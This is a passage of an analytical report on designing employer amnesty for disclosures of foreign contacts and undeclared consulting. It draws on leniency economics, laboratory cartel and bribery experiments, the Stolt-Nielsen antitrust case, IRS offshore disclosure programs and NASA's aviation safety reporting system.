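If V is 10 and δ is 0.9, the future reports are worth 90 today. Suppose breaking the promise would save the company 50. If staff are certain to find out, the company keeps its promise, because breaking it would lose the 90. If there is only a 50% chance that they find out, the expected loss is 45, so the company does better by breaking it.

Reputation is therefore weakest in some of the cases that matter most. An engineer with access to model weights could do enormous damage, so the harm avoided by cutting that engineer off may outweigh the value of years of future reports. Useful reports may also be rare, and managers who expect to leave or whose company is about to be sold may care little about next year's reports.

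Confidentiality makes the problem harder. It protects the engineer from gossip and perhaps from reprisals, but it also prevents colleagues from seeing whether the company kept its word. Even if they notice that the engineer changed projects, they cannot tell a punishment from a reasonable precaution or an ordinary transfer. Yearly totals would be more convincing if they were published by an outside reviewer with access to the files, provided the numbers were large enough to hide individuals. The company could also put the promise in a contract, which would add legal consequences for breaking it, though at-will employment complicates this.

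### The costs of forgiveness

Forgiveness can encourage the behavior it excuses, a problem that economists call moral hazard. Suppose an engineer would gain 5 from an undeclared consulting job, after allowing for the effort. The engineer turns it down if there is a 10% chance of being caught and losing 100, but may accept if they can keep the money and confess later without penalty. *The Effectiveness of Leniency Programs when Firms choose the Degree of Collusion* (Emons, 2020) finds that leniency does not work on sufficiently patient companies and may even increase collusion.

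Kaplow and Shavell's answer is to impose a modest penalty on people who report themselves. Confiscating the fee removes the reason for accepting the job, and giving a warning for a first lapse leaves room for a harsher response to a second. But every penalty also discourages reporting, and an engineer who already fears reprisal may be unable to bear much more. It makes sense to penalize engineers for undeclared work they chose to do, but not for having been threatened.

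*Leniency Policies and Illegal Transactions* (Buccirossi and Spagnolo, 2005) shows that badly designed leniency can also enable one-off illegal deals that would otherwise fail. Someone who has done their part can threaten to report the other side if it does not deliver. An employee selling secrets could use an amnesty this way to make sure the buyer pays. The danger is small if the buyer is a foreign officer who has little to fear from exposure, and excluding deliberate sales from the amnesty would remove most of it.

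Another worry is that only people with minor lapses will come forward. Spagnolo describes a model by Alexander and Cohen in which offenders who gained little report and give up their gains, while those who gained a lot stay silent and risk being caught. Motta and Polo similarly find that the most profitable cartels stay silent. An employer's rule would probably attract the engineer with the awkward consultancy and miss someone like Ding.

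Reports of minor lapses are useful because they can prevent serious ones and may lead investigators to someone who would never confess. But a rise in reports is poor evidence that a company has fewer spies, because the people who report may not be the ones of greatest concern.

A foreign service could also tell an employee to make a false or partial confession. Suppose the employee admits to the consultancy and the two answers but hides that they also sent a file. If the company rewards candor by closing the case, the employee gains its trust and may face fewer questions later. A trusted no-fault promise makes this trick easier, because the employee risks little by admitting the small offense. Criminal groups have reason to adjust to forgiveness. In the model that Gamba, Immordino and Piccolo present in *Corruption, organized crime and the bright side of subversion of law*, crime bosses respond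 to an amnesty for their subordinates by bribing officials.

Kaplow and Shavell's fuller model, in which people can commit several different acts, offers a partial defense. The authority keeps examining people who admit to lesser acts and gives the maximum penalty to anyone it catches lying. Suppose that maximum is 100, and that honest reporters receive a penalty of 30 for the most serious act and 10 for a lesser one. The authority should examine 30% of people who admit to nothing and about 22% of those who admit to the lesser act. A person guilty of the serious act who admits only to the lesser one receives a penalty of 10 at once and faces an expected further penalty of 20, so lying gains them nothing.

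In that model, the authority does not need to examine people who admit to the worst act, because they have nothing left to hide. An employer must still investigate, because someone who confesses to sending one file may have sent others, and the company has to trace the damage in any case. It can promise not to punish what the employee truthfully discloses, while treating the report as a lead to check and withdrawing protection if the employee deliberately lies.

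Checking can also harm honest people. An honest engineer may find the questioning as unpleasant as a punishment, or may forget an embarrassing detail and look like a liar. Kaplow and Shavell point out that when examinations in their basic model make mistakes, only innocent people receive the penalty for hiding something, because every guilty person has already confessed. Real companies will not get confessions from everyone, but the result is a reason not to treat a gap in someone's story as a lie without evidence that it was deliberate.

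This trick is also risky for the foreign service. A false confession draws attention to an employee whom the security team might never have noticed, and may expose a recruiter or a payment route. A service with a well-placed source would often prefer silence. The tactic makes more sense when the service expects an investigation anyway, so a company should be most careful with partial confessions that arrive just after it has announced an investigation.

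## Laboratory experiments on leniency and self-reporting

Economists have tested parts of this theory by paying students to play games in which they can break a rule with another player and then report it. The researchers can see every offense, including those nobody reports.

Most of these experiments study price-fixing by companies, where everyone involved has chosen to take part. An experiment on bribery is closer to the situation of an engineer under pressure, because one person makes a demand, the other gives in, and the first can retaliate if reported.

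### Cartel games

Apesteguia, Dufwenberg and Selten (2003), in *Blowing the Whistle*, ran what they believed was the first laboratory study of leniency, with 156 participants in Bonn. Participants played companies in groups of three, each choosing a price between 91 and 100 for a product that cost 90 to make. The company with the lowest price won the whole market, so competition should have pushed the price down to 91. Before choosing, they could chat online for ten minutes if all three agreed, and chatting counted as forming a cartel. After seeing one another's prices, each member could report the cartel. Each group played only once.

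Under the ordinary rules, every cartel member paid 10% of its revenue if one of them reported the cartel, but under leniency a lone reporter paid nothing. Leniency lowered the average market price from 96.58 to 93.73, close to the 92.25 in groups that could not talk. Half of the groups formed a cartel under leniency, compared with two thirds under the ordinary rules, and members reported 71% of cartels instead of 50%. The reporting rates come from only seven or eight cartels under each set of rules. The fall in prices was statistically significant, but the difference in how many groups formed a cartel was not.

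Members reported every cartel in which any of the three charged less than the full 100, so reporting seems to have been partly a way to punish cheats. A promise of leniency can expose a cartel whose members have fallen out without exposing one whose members get along.

One-time games probably overstate how well leniency works, because players never have to deal again with the partners they report. Hinloopen and Soetevent (2008), in *Laboratory evidence on the effectiveness of corporate leniency programs*, had the same people play together repeatedly. Leniency still led to fewer cartels, and those that formed were worse at keeping prices high and broke up sooner.

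The most detailed of these experiments involved 390 people in Stockholm and Rome. Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues (2008), in *Fines, Leniency and Rewards in Antitrust*, put them in pairs, with a 15% chance of new partners after each round. The competitive price was 3, and a pair earned the most when both charged 9. A pair formed a cartel by discussing prices. Where there was enforcement, the authority had a 10% chance each round of detecting a cartel and fining both members 200 points, and either member could report it. Players could report before their partner saw their price, so they could undercut the cartel and report it at the same time.

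Under the fines-only rule, a reporter paid the full fine. Under leniency, a lone reporter paid nothing, and under the reward rule they also received their partner's fine.

| | No enforcement | Fines only | Leniency | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Players outside a cartel who tried to form one | 84% | 57% | 38% | 48% |
| Pairs in a cartel, average per round | 96% | 58% | 26% | 23% |
| Cartels reported by a member, per round | Not possible | 9% | 51% | 94% |
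| Average price, all pairs | 4.92 | 5.35 | 4.85 | 3.97 |
| Average price within cartels | 4.97 | 6.14 | 7.02 | 5.34 |

Leniency more than halved the number of cartels compared with fines alone and made reporting far more common. But average prices were about the same as with no enforcement, because the cartels that survived charged more. The cartel average of 7.02 somewhat exaggerates this. Under leniency, a player who undercut the agreed price usually reported the cartel too, so the price war that followed happened outside any cartel and did not count toward that average. In the first round of a new cartel, where this distortion is smaller, the average price was 6.66 under leniency and 5.93 without enforcement.

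Bigoni and colleagues think the surviving cartels were more stable because players had learned how much they would lose from a betrayal. Pairs rarely formed a new cartel after one player had reported the other, and prices then stayed low. An employer's amnesty could likewise increase reports sharply while making the arrangements that remain hidden harder to break.

Players in that experiment could exchange only proposed prices. *Leniency Programs and the Design of Antitrust* (Dijkstra, Haan and Schoonbeek, 2020) found that leniency had little effect when players could write to each other freely. Foreign recruiters rely on long, friendly conversations, so experiments that allow almost no conversation may overstate how well forgiveness would work against them.

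Rewards for reporting had mixed results. In Stockholm and Rome, players reported 118 of 120 cartels in the first round, and prices fell. But more players tried to form a cartel than under leniency alone, apparently to betray their partner and collect the reward. Apesteguia and colleagues suspected the same motive in Bonn, where three quarters of groups formed a cartel when players who reported could share the others' fines. Paying staff for reports might therefore tempt them to seek out real foreign contacts as well as invent them.

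### When the other side can retaliate

In 2011 Kaushik Basu, then chief economic adviser to the Indian government, proposed no longer punishing people who were forced to pay a bribe for something they were entitled to, such as a passport. He expected that they would report bribes more often and that officials would therefore demand fewer. The economist Jean Drèze objected that an official who escaped conviction could harass the person who had reported him.

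Abbink, Dasgupta and colleagues (2013), in *Letting the Briber Go Free*, tested both claims on 360 students in Hyderabad. Half played officials and half played citizens. An official could provide the service, in which case both players received 500 rupees, or demand a bribe of up to 200. The citizen could refuse, which left them with only 50 rupees, pay quietly, or pay and report the demand. A report raised the chance of conviction from 5% to 40%. The experiment had four versions, with 45 officials and 45 citizens in each:

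| Rule | Citizens who paid and reported | Officials who demanded a bribe |
|---|---|---|
| Conviction punishes both players | 25% | 38% |
| Citizen immune and gets the bribe back | 59% | 24% |
| Same, but an unconvicted official can retaliate | 42% | 38% |
| Same, but the citizen does not get the bribe back | Not clearly different from 25% | 27% |

The 42% comes from *Kicking Back on Kickbacks* (Jain, 2012), a separate account by one of the economists. Immunity raised reporting by 34 percentage points, and the threat of retaliation removed half of that gain. The threat also erased the whole fall in bribe demands, but this result is less certain because the original fall, from 17 officials to 11, was only marginally significant.

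Retaliation cost the official 50 rupees and took 150 from the citizen. Officials had nothing to gain by it, since the game was then over, but 44% retaliated anyway. If the official demanded 150 rupees and there was immunity but no retaliation, a citizen could expect to end up with 360 rupees by reporting and 307.5 by staying quiet, a gain of 52.5 from reporting. A 44% chance of retaliation whenever the official escaped conviction reduced that expected gain by about 40 rupees, to about 13. If the demand was 100 rupees, the same risk made reporting slightly worse than staying quiet.

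The citizens in this game were also protected from retaliation if the official was convicted, but a foreign state can punish an engineer's parent whether or not the employer believes the engineer's report. If convicted officials could have retaliated at the same rate as other officials, the average cost of retaliation would have been 66 rupees, and reporting would have paid only for demands close to the maximum of 200. The experiment therefore probably understates how much the threat of reprisal would discourage reporting by an engineer with family within the foreign state's reach.

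Abbink and colleagues suggest giving reporters anonymity and rotating officials between posts to make retaliation harder, but they did not test either measure. An employer could try only anonymity, because it has no control over where foreign intelligence officers are posted.

Citizens were much more likely to report large demands than small ones. When citizens had immunity and officials could not retaliate, reporting had the higher expected payoff for a demand of any size, yet many citizens paid small bribes and said nothing. Abbink and colleagues think these citizens saw a small demand as acceptable, or even fairly kind. If employees react the same way, recruiters who start with harmless questions and modest fees avoid being reported when reporting would be easiest. A promise of forgiveness alone would not change this. Training could help by telling staff that the company wants to hear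 about small requests.

The experiment also gives some evidence on whether forgiveness makes people more willing to do wrong. Jain reported that 17% of citizens refused to pay when both sides were liable and 19% when citizens were immune. People who refuse at such a high cost are probably acting on principle, and immunity did not seem to weaken that principle, as Drèze had worried it might by making the payment of bribes seem acceptable.

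Results may differ when both sides want the deal. Abbink and colleagues describe an experiment by Engel, Görg and Yu in which the citizen offered a bribe in return for a favor, and punishing only the official made corrupt deals more common. This fits the argument for excluding deliberate sales from an amnesty.

The version without a refund is harder to interpret. Citizens lost the money even if the official was convicted, so reporting could not benefit them financially and exposed them to retaliation. Abbink and colleagues conclude that people report mainly for reasons other than money, partly because removing the refund made no statistically significant difference once officials could retaliate. But with 45 citizens in each group, the experiment could have missed a real difference, and reporting did fall back toward its level before immunity. An employer would be unwise to assume that people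 will report out of conscience when reporting can only harm them.

### What carries over to an employer

The sums in these games were small. Participants earned about €11 on average in Bonn, about €25 in Stockholm and Rome, and a little under $10 in Hyderabad. Nobody risked a career, a visa or a relative's safety. Students may gamble a few euros when they would not gamble their livelihoods, so the percentages cannot predict how many employees would report.

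The researchers also told participants the chances of detection, which an engineer would have to guess. Immunity encouraged reporting and retaliation discouraged it. The direction of these effects is more likely than their size to hold outside the laboratory.

The experiments in Bonn, Stockholm, Rome and Hyderabad are least informative about whether staff will believe an employer's promise of leniency. The researchers varied the penalty, the chance of detection and the threat of reprisal, but they always kept the promise, so anyone promised exemption from a fine for reporting received it. The retaliation in Hyderabad came from the official whom the citizen had reported. An engineer has to fear that an employer will withdraw its promise after hearing the report, and no version of the experiments let the authority that had promised immunity do this.

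The games also had only one authority. Bodnar, Fremerey and colleagues recount that Lufthansa received full immunity from fines after reporting an air cargo cartel, but Deutsche Bahn soon sued it for €1.76 billion in damages. An employer's promise of amnesty likewise doesn't bind others who could take action against the employee.

The argument that a company will keep its promise of leniency to protect its reputation assumes that managers punish only when doing so benefits the company. The experiments in Stockholm and Rome give some reason to doubt this. In the fines-only version of the game, players whose partner alone had cheated reported the partner 29% of the time, even though reporting meant paying the full 200-point fine themselves. Reporting was no less common in a further version in Rome, where players never met the same partner twice and so could not improve their own later rounds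 by punishing a cheat. A manager who feels betrayed by an engineer's secret consultancy might also want to punish it, even if the company would do better in the long run by keeping its promise. This is a reason to give the decision to somebody who does not manage the engineer.

An experiment could test the promise directly by adding a third player as the employer. This player would promise not to punish anyone who reported a contact and, after receiving a report, would choose whether to take some of the reporter's earnings for themselves. In some groups everyone would learn what the employer had done, and in others only the reporter would know. Comparing the groups would show how much reporting depends on staff seeing that the employer kept its word.

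## Records of government amnesty and leniency programs

In the laboratory, the authority always kept its promise. Two American agencies have made similar promises with far more at stake, and some of those who came forward accused the agencies of breaking them. The Justice Department promised a shipping company leniency for confessing to a cartel, then indicted it. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) invited people with undeclared foreign accounts to come forward, then reinterpreted the terms of its offer while some of them were still waiting to settle.

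### From one application a year to one a month

*The U.S. Corporate Leniency Policy* (Klawiter, 2019) traces the American leniency policy for cartels to an offer from a defense lawyer. The lawyer gave the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, which prosecutes cartels, evidence of a cartel it knew nothing about. In return, the Division agreed not to prosecute the lawyer's client or the client's executives. In April 1978, the head of the Division announced that the same bargain was open to others, and some of the corporate lawyers in the audience laughed nervously. Klawiter worked at the Division and later represented companies seeking leniency.

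Hammond (2002), a senior Division official, writes in *Status Report* that this discretionary policy drew roughly one application a year. The 1993 revision made amnesty automatic for companies that reported before an investigation began and possible for those that reported afterwards. It also protected from prosecution all officers, directors and employees who cooperated. Only the first company in each cartel could benefit, and the Department of Justice's *Corporate Leniency Policy* excluded any company that had coerced others or had clearly led the cartel.

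By March 2002 the US Justice Department's Antitrust Division was receiving more than one leniency application a month. Companies sometimes called less than a business day after a rival had become first in line for leniency. In the vitamins cartel, the successful applicant paid no criminal fine, while Hoffmann-La Roche paid $500 million and BASF paid $225 million.

This increase is usually cited as evidence that automatic forgiveness works better than discretionary forgiveness, but the penalties for staying silent also changed. Klawiter recalls that many defense lawyers doubted the 1993 policy because the maximum corporate fine was only $10 million, too little to make clients report friendly competitors. In October 1996 the Division used a different sentencing law to obtain a $100 million fine from Archer Daniels Midland, a food-processing company. Klawiter dates the lawyers' enthusiasm for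 leniency to that fine.

The record is good evidence that the reforms worked as a package, but weak evidence for any one of them. Hammond gives an average for the whole period after 1993, so his figures don't separate the effect of the automatic rule from that of the larger fines. The new protection for employees may also have mattered, since executives who expect to go to prison have little reason to let their company confess.

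### Counting cartels that nobody can see

More applications do not necessarily mean fewer cartels. Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, looked for a way to infer the number of hidden cartels from the number the authorities found. He used every indictment and every information (a criminal charge filed without a grand jury) that the Division issued against cartels from 1985 to 2005.

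Suppose there are 100 cartels, the authority finds 10% of them each year, and 10 new ones form to replace them. If leniency doubles the detection rate, the authority finds 20 in the first year. Discoveries then fall as the number of cartels shrinks, eventually settling at 10 a year if 10 new cartels still form annually, or at 6 if only 6 form because companies now fear betrayal. A jump in discoveries points to better detection, and a later fall below the starting level points to deterrence.

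Miller found that discoveries peaked after the 1993 revision and then fell, and his statistical tests were consistent with improvements in both detection and deterrence. This inference depends on whether prosecutors pursued the same kinds of cartel throughout. If they turned to larger and slower cases, discoveries could fall even if just as many cartels were forming.

*Price-Fixing Hits Home* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2015) covers 524 cartels that the US Justice Department prosecuted between 1961 and 2013. Among the 247 with enough data for the main analysis, the paper found no link between the department's 1993 leniency policy and how soon cartels broke up. It suggests that leniency drew enforcement toward international cartels of large companies and away from local cartels, such as those of highway contractors, that prosecutors had pursued in the 1970s and 1980s. Fewer cartels formed after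 1993, but the difference was not statistically significant, so the paper's conclusion that the policy deterred new cartels is stronger than its estimate supports.

The European Union introduced leniency for cartel members in 1996 and clarified in 2002 who would qualify for full amnesty. *Corporate Leniency Programs for Antitrust* (Hinloopen, Onderstal and Soetevent, 2023) reviews studies of both steps. After the 1996 change, investigations became about a year and a half shorter and fines rose, but Brenner found no increase in the number of cartels detected. Hoang and colleagues found that the 2002 reform did increase self-reporting, which fits the American experience that clear terms bring more people forward. The European evidence has similar limits to the American evidence. The rules changed in every member state at once, so researchers had no comparable group of unaffected countries,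 and undetected cartels are missing from all of these data.

### The Stolt-Nielsen agreement

Stolt-Nielsen ran parcel tankers, ships that carry several liquid cargoes in separate tanks. Kauffman (2007), the federal judge who ended the case against the company, found in *United States v. Stolt-Nielsen S.A.* that it had begun dividing up customers with two competitors, Odfjell and Jo Tankers, in 1998. In early 2002 its general counsel, Paul O'Brien, found a memo on his desk that discussed the arrangement. He reported his concerns to the chairman, Samuel Cooperman, and resigned in March. The company then ordered staff to stop colluding, held compulsory training around the world and told its competitors about the new policy.

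O'Brien sued, and in November 2002 the Wall Street Journal reported his allegations. The Antitrust Division opened an investigation. Days later the company's outside lawyer asked whether leniency was still available. In December the Division gave the company a marker, which holds an applicant's place as first in line while the applicant gathers evidence.

Stolt-Nielsen and the Division signed a conditional leniency agreement on 15 January 2003. The Division promised not to prosecute the company for anything it had done before that date in connection with the cartel, and extended the promise to directors, officers and employees who cooperated truthfully. Stolt-Nielsen stated that it had taken "prompt and effective action" to end its part in the cartel once it discovered the activity. The agreement did not define those words or give a date of discovery.

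Richard Wingfield, the executive who had been running the arrangement, handed over his journals and found the list of customers the companies had divided among themselves, which became the Division's best evidence. Stolt-Nielsen's competitors pleaded guilty and paid a total of $62 million, and three of their executives went to prison. The judge found that the Division could not have convicted any company in the industry without Stolt-Nielsen's help.

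On 8 April 2003, less than three months after signing, the Division suspended the agreement, saying it had evidence that the company had continued to collude after March 2002. Its only source in the cartel at that point was an employee of Jo Tankers who himself received immunity. The Division did not ask Wingfield or Cooperman for their side. It arrested Wingfield that June and formally withdrew the company's leniency in March 2004.

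Stolt-Nielsen and Wingfield asked a court to stop the prosecution before it began, and won in January 2005. Willkie (2008), a law firm's summary of the litigation, explains that the government could not cancel the agreement until a court had decided whether the other side had broken it. An appeals court reversed this ruling in 2006. It held that the separation of powers prevented judges from forbidding an indictment, although the defendants could rely on the agreement once the government had charged them. A grand jury indicted the company, Wingfield and Cooperman that September.

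Kauffman dismissed the charges on 29 November 2007. He treated the agreement as a binding contract, read its unclear terms against the Division because the Division had written them, and required the Division to prove a serious breach, which it failed to do. Stolt-Nielsen had competed hard for contracts that the cartel had once assigned to others, and Wingfield had refused to withdraw a bid when Odfjell's executives demanded it. Most of the witnesses against him worked for the competitors he had exposed and were testifying in exchange for immunity or lighter sentences. One of Stolt-Nielsen's own managers had first said that the collusion ended in March 2002, but changed his account after the Division threatened to revoke his immunity.

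The judge also held that the Division could not withdraw its promise on the basis of facts it had known when it signed. He wrote that the Division had received the benefit of its bargain but the defendants had not. The department disagreed with the ruling but did not appeal. The Department of Justice's *Justice Department Will Not Appeal Stolt-Nielsen Decision* (2007) notes that Stolt-Nielsen was the only company the department had ever tried to remove from the program.

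Wingfield's position was the closest to an employee's. He had no lawyer of his own when he gave up the evidence, and he depended on an agreement negotiated by a company that had its own reasons to hand over proof of what its staff had done. The promise protected him, but only after an arrest, an indictment and more than four years of uncertainty. An engineer whose visa depends on a job could have to leave the country long before winning a case like that.

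### How applicants responded

Klawiter writes that the public breach in Stolt-Nielsen strained relations between the Division and defense lawyers, but that applications to the program kept increasing. In the reputation model of employer promises, staff stop reporting once they learn of a betrayal. Companies seem to have reacted less strongly, perhaps because many other applicants had kept their immunity and a court eventually enforced Stolt-Nielsen's agreement too.

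The Division also revised its terms after losing the Stolt-Nielsen case. According to New England Biz Law Update (2009), the Division stated that a company generally discovers illegal activity when its board or lawyers first learn of it, even if senior executives had taken part earlier. Lawyers quoted in the article suspected that the defeat had prompted the change. The Division had published much the same definition in 1998 but had not included it in its agreement with Stolt-Nielsen.

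Applications later fell. Corporate fines, most of which came from cases that began with leniency, totaled about $700 million over the three years to 2018, after exceeding $1 billion a year for four years in a row. Klawiter attributes part of the decline to broken trust. In 2014 the Division charged the bank UBS, a leniency applicant, with a different offense from the one it had reported. In 2017 the Division issued guidance that leniency covered antitrust crimes only and that prosecutors could exclude some highly culpable employees when a company reported late.

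Klawiter represents applicants and would benefit from generous terms. He also lists other possible causes, including the loss of experienced prosecutors and the growing cost of applying in many countries at once, and concedes that nobody knows exactly how much each contributed. The complaints about UBS are still a useful warning to employers. An engineer who reports a consultancy and is then dismissed for discussing work on a personal phone would feel just as cheated, even if the employer's promise never mentioned phones.

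The Department of Justice's Antitrust Division changed its leniency policy in April 2022. *Antitrust Division Updates* (Price and Burnham, 2022) describes this as the first change since 1993. The Department's *Leniency Policy* page states that the Division judges each application under the terms in force when the applicant received its marker.

### Offshore accounts

Americans with foreign bank accounts above a certain size must report them to the government each year, even if they owe no tax on them. For a long time, the government rarely enforced this rule. The Treasury estimated in 2002 that fewer than 20% of the people covered might be complying, and it had imposed civil penalties in only two cases since 1993.

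In 2003 the IRS offered reduced penalties to people who had used offshore payment cards to avoid tax. About 1,326 applied and paid roughly $225 million. More than half had already declared their foreign income and paid the tax, and had only failed to file the report on their foreign accounts. Among those who owed tax, the median debt was $5,400. These figures come from the Taxpayer Advocate Service's *An Analysis of Tax Settlement Programs as Amnesties*. The service is an independent office within the IRS that represents taxpayers, so it knew the programs closely and had a duty to criticize them.

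Congress greatly increased the penalties in 2004, and the IRS opened a larger program in 2009. Participants paid their back taxes, a further 20% of those taxes, and an "offshore penalty" based on the highest balance their accounts had reached. Later versions of the program raised the offshore penalty.

| Program | Offshore penalty, as a share of the highest balance | Years considered |
|---|---|---|
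| 2009 | 20% | 6 |
| 2011 | 25% | 8 |
| 2012 | 27.5% | 8 |
| 2014 | Up to 50% | 8 |

The programs succeeded as a way of collecting money. By October 2016, about 55,800 people had paid more than $9.9 billion, an average of about $177,000 each. The IRS later put the total at $11.1 billion.

The IRS's offshore disclosure programs worked much less well for people who had made small mistakes, because the penalty depended on the size of the account rather than the tax owed. Suppose an account held a steady $100,000 and earned 2% a year, taxed at 25%. Six years of unpaid tax would come to $3,000, but the offshore penalty would be $20,000. Among participants with the smallest accounts, the median penalty was nearly six times the median unpaid tax in the 2009 program and more than eight times in the 2011 program. People without a lawyer or accountant generally paid even more. InvestmentNews' *Worst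 nightmare as IRS wants $550K in penalties over $4K tax bill* describes a participant who faced penalties more than 130 times his tax bill.

Some of these people would have done better outside the program. An older procedure let taxpayers correct their returns without a penalty if the IRS had not yet contacted them. In 2009 the IRS discouraged this and warned that "quiet" disclosures could lead to prosecution. Participants could leave the program, but the IRS said it would then examine all the relevant years and impose every applicable penalty. The Taxpayer Advocate Service thinks this threat was partly a bluff, since so many examinations would have been a poor use of staff, but it frightened some people into accepting a penalty designed for deliberate evaders.

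Participation rose from 1,326 to 55,800 over years in which penalties went up, foreign governments and banks began to share more information, and the press covered prosecutions. The Taxpayer Advocate Service names these as likely reasons for the rise, so the rise does not show that people liked the terms. No one knows how many people stayed away. The Taxpayer Advocate Service's *Most Serious Problems IRS Offshore Voluntary Disclosure Programs* counts fewer than 28,000 submissions by September 2012, when five to seven million U.S. citizens lived abroad, but not all of them had accounts to report.

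### A change of terms after people had come forward

The IRS published the rules of the 2009 program as questions and answers. In answer 35, it said examiners would compare the 20% offshore penalty with the penalties a person would otherwise face. This mattered most to people whose mistakes were innocent, because their ordinary penalties could be lower.

On 1 March 2011, after people had already handed over their records, the IRS reinterpreted these terms in an internal memo. It did not publish the memo, so its agents had to tell tax advisers about the change one at a time. The Taxpayer Advocate Service pointed out that some agents had settled with other clients of the same advisers on the better terms only a week earlier. An IRS spokeswoman told InvestmentNews that accusations of a bait-and-switch were "inaccurate," because anyone who disliked the result could opt out and argue for less.

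The head of the service, Nina Olson, tried to make the IRS honor its original answer. In *Taxpayer Advocate Directive 2011-1*, Olson (2011) ordered two IRS divisions to apply that answer, and to take other steps, within 15 business days. The IRS appealed instead. Olson replied to the deputy commissioner in September and then sent the dispute to the commissioner as formal recommendations. The law required a response within three months, but she could not dictate what it would be. Stolt-Nielsen, by contrast, could eventually take its agreement to a judge who had the power to enforce it.

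The IRS later offered milder terms to people whose violations were not deliberate, with a 5% penalty for those living in the United States. It offered the same terms to some people who were still in the older program. But the Taxpayer Advocate Service (2018) reports that it refused refunds to people who had already signed agreements to pay more. People who had come forward and settled quickly could therefore pay several times as much as similar people who had waited.

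A well-meaning employer could repeat this mistake. If a company first gives written warnings for undeclared consulting work and later decides to forgive it, the engineers who trusted the first offer will still have warnings on file. Removing those warnings would take almost no effort and would show the remaining staff that they don't need to wait for better terms.

### Terms an employer could borrow

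The marker is probably the most useful part of the antitrust program. An engineer who suspects that a client is a foreign officer may need several days to find a lawyer or check old messages. If the company began an investigation during those days, the engineer might lose protection while preparing to report. A company could let staff record, in one sentence, that they have a foreign contact to discuss. Their protection would start at that moment, under the rules then in force.

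The company would also need to define its conditions. Requiring reports within 30 days of a named event, such as the first payment or the first request for company information, is easier to apply than requiring "prompt" reports, which invites the kind of argument that Stolt-Nielsen had over "discovery." Some employees will miss the deadline for good reasons, so the company could make protection automatic within the period and possible afterwards, much as the 1993 policy distinguishes between companies that report before and after an investigation begins.

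A company will have to deal with people who might be lying, as antitrust and tax officials did. The accusation against Stolt-Nielsen came from competitors it had exposed, and an engineer who names a colleague may also face a counter-accusation. Before withdrawing protection, the company could tell the engineer what it believes was false, hear a reply, and let someone outside the security team decide whether the evidence proves a deliberate lie. It could suspend the engineer's access in the meantime if the danger seemed serious. Whoever decides needs the power to bind the company, because an internal advocate with only Olson's authority could be overruled even when right.

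Both agencies received many more disclosures when staying silent was becoming riskier, as the economic models predict. In one case fines were growing, and in the other the agency was getting better information about foreign accounts. Neither record can show how many people would have come forward because of the promise of leniency alone.

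## Records of non-punitive reporting in aviation and health care

Aviation has a much fuller record than cartel enforcement of how people respond to a promise that they will not be punished for reporting. American pilots, air traffic controllers and other aviation workers send in thousands of safety reports every month, many of them about their own mistakes, whereas a company that confesses to taking part in a cartel usually does so once, through lawyers.

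The American system grew out of a crash on 1 December 1974, when the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control while approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, in a storm. They descended to 1,800 feet too early and hit a ridge, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountaintop. That airline warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning other airlines' pilots, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

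The other airline was United, according to *Safety through confidentiality*, an article from the American pilots' association AOPA. United said it had also told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation. Linda Connell, a former director of the reporting system, recalls that the FAA "didn't know what to do with the information."

### Why pilots would not report to the FAA

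The FAA started its own reporting program in April 1975 and offered to waive disciplinary action against people who used it, but hardly anyone did. Eisenbraun (1980), in *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*, traces this to earlier disappointments. Pilots who had helped the FAA study near collisions in the 1960s and early 1970s believed that it had manipulated the data or left some out. From 1968 to 1971, the FAA had also run a near-miss reporting program. It withdrew the promise of immunity after about a year, and reports fell so far that it abandoned the program.

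The pilots' union told the FAA that if it wanted a reporting system, someone else would have to receive the reports. The FAA turned to NASA, which studied human error in flight but had no power to punish pilots. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened on 15 April 1976. Billings, a NASA researcher, counted 1,464 reports in its first quarter. According to AOPA's article, the FAA's program received no reports in its first six months. Eisenbraun describes a roughly tenfold rise under NASA, which implies that the FAA had received some, but both accounts show a large increase.

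This is some of the best evidence that the choice of receiver matters, because the FAA had offered to waive discipline before NASA became involved. But NASA's involvement wasn't the only change. The FAA also persuaded the main pilots' and controllers' organizations to recommend the new system to their members, and Connell also credits the FAA's deputy administrator for insisting on strong immunity. Pilots may have responded to their union's advice as much as to NASA's independence, though that advice depended partly on NASA's independence.

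### What happens to a report

Suppose a pilot misreads an instruction and climbs above the assigned altitude. FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out what follows if the pilot reports it:

1. The pilot describes the event on a paper or online form, which includes an identification strip for the pilot's name and contact details.
2. NASA checks whether the report describes a crime or an accident. It sends crimes to the Justice Department and accidents to the National Transportation Safety Board, with a copy to the FAA in both cases and the names left in.
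3. For any other report, NASA stamps the strip with the time and returns it to the pilot without keeping a copy. Before that, an analyst may contact the pilot for more detail.
4. NASA deletes everything that could identify the people involved. In its public database, the airport becomes "ZZZ." If the danger is urgent, NASA alerts the FAA and others once the names are gone.
5. If the FAA learns of the altitude mistake from another source, such as a controller, it may investigate and record a violation. The pilot can then produce the stamped strip to avoid a fine or a suspended license.

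The waiver in the last step has four conditions. The violation must have been inadvertent. It must not involve a crime, an accident or evidence that the pilot is unqualified or incompetent. The FAA must not have found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years. The pilot must prove that the report went to NASA within 10 days of the violation, or of when the pilot knew or should have known about it.

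Pilots therefore have two protections. Confidentiality prevents the FAA from learning about a mistake through the report, and the waiver limits the penalty if the agency finds out some other way. The pilot holds the only proof of filing, so the FAA does not know who has reported unless the pilot discloses it.

The waiver also covers a pilot who files because a controller has already noticed the mistake, as long as the 10 days have not run out. By contrast, a cartel member who waited until investigators called could lose automatic amnesty. The FAA can be more lenient because pilots do not plan inadvertent mistakes so that they can report them later.

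### The attempt to withdraw immunity

The original waiver was broader. One timely report protected everyone involved in an incident, and the FAA stopped investigating when it learned that a report existed. In March 1979 the head of the FAA, Langhorne Bond, proposed to abolish the waiver while keeping the reports anonymous. He told Congress that the FAA had completed 324 enforcement actions against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, but that the waiver had blocked another 116. Those 116 were about a quarter of the total. He also said that at least one airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file whenever they might have come close to breaking a rule.

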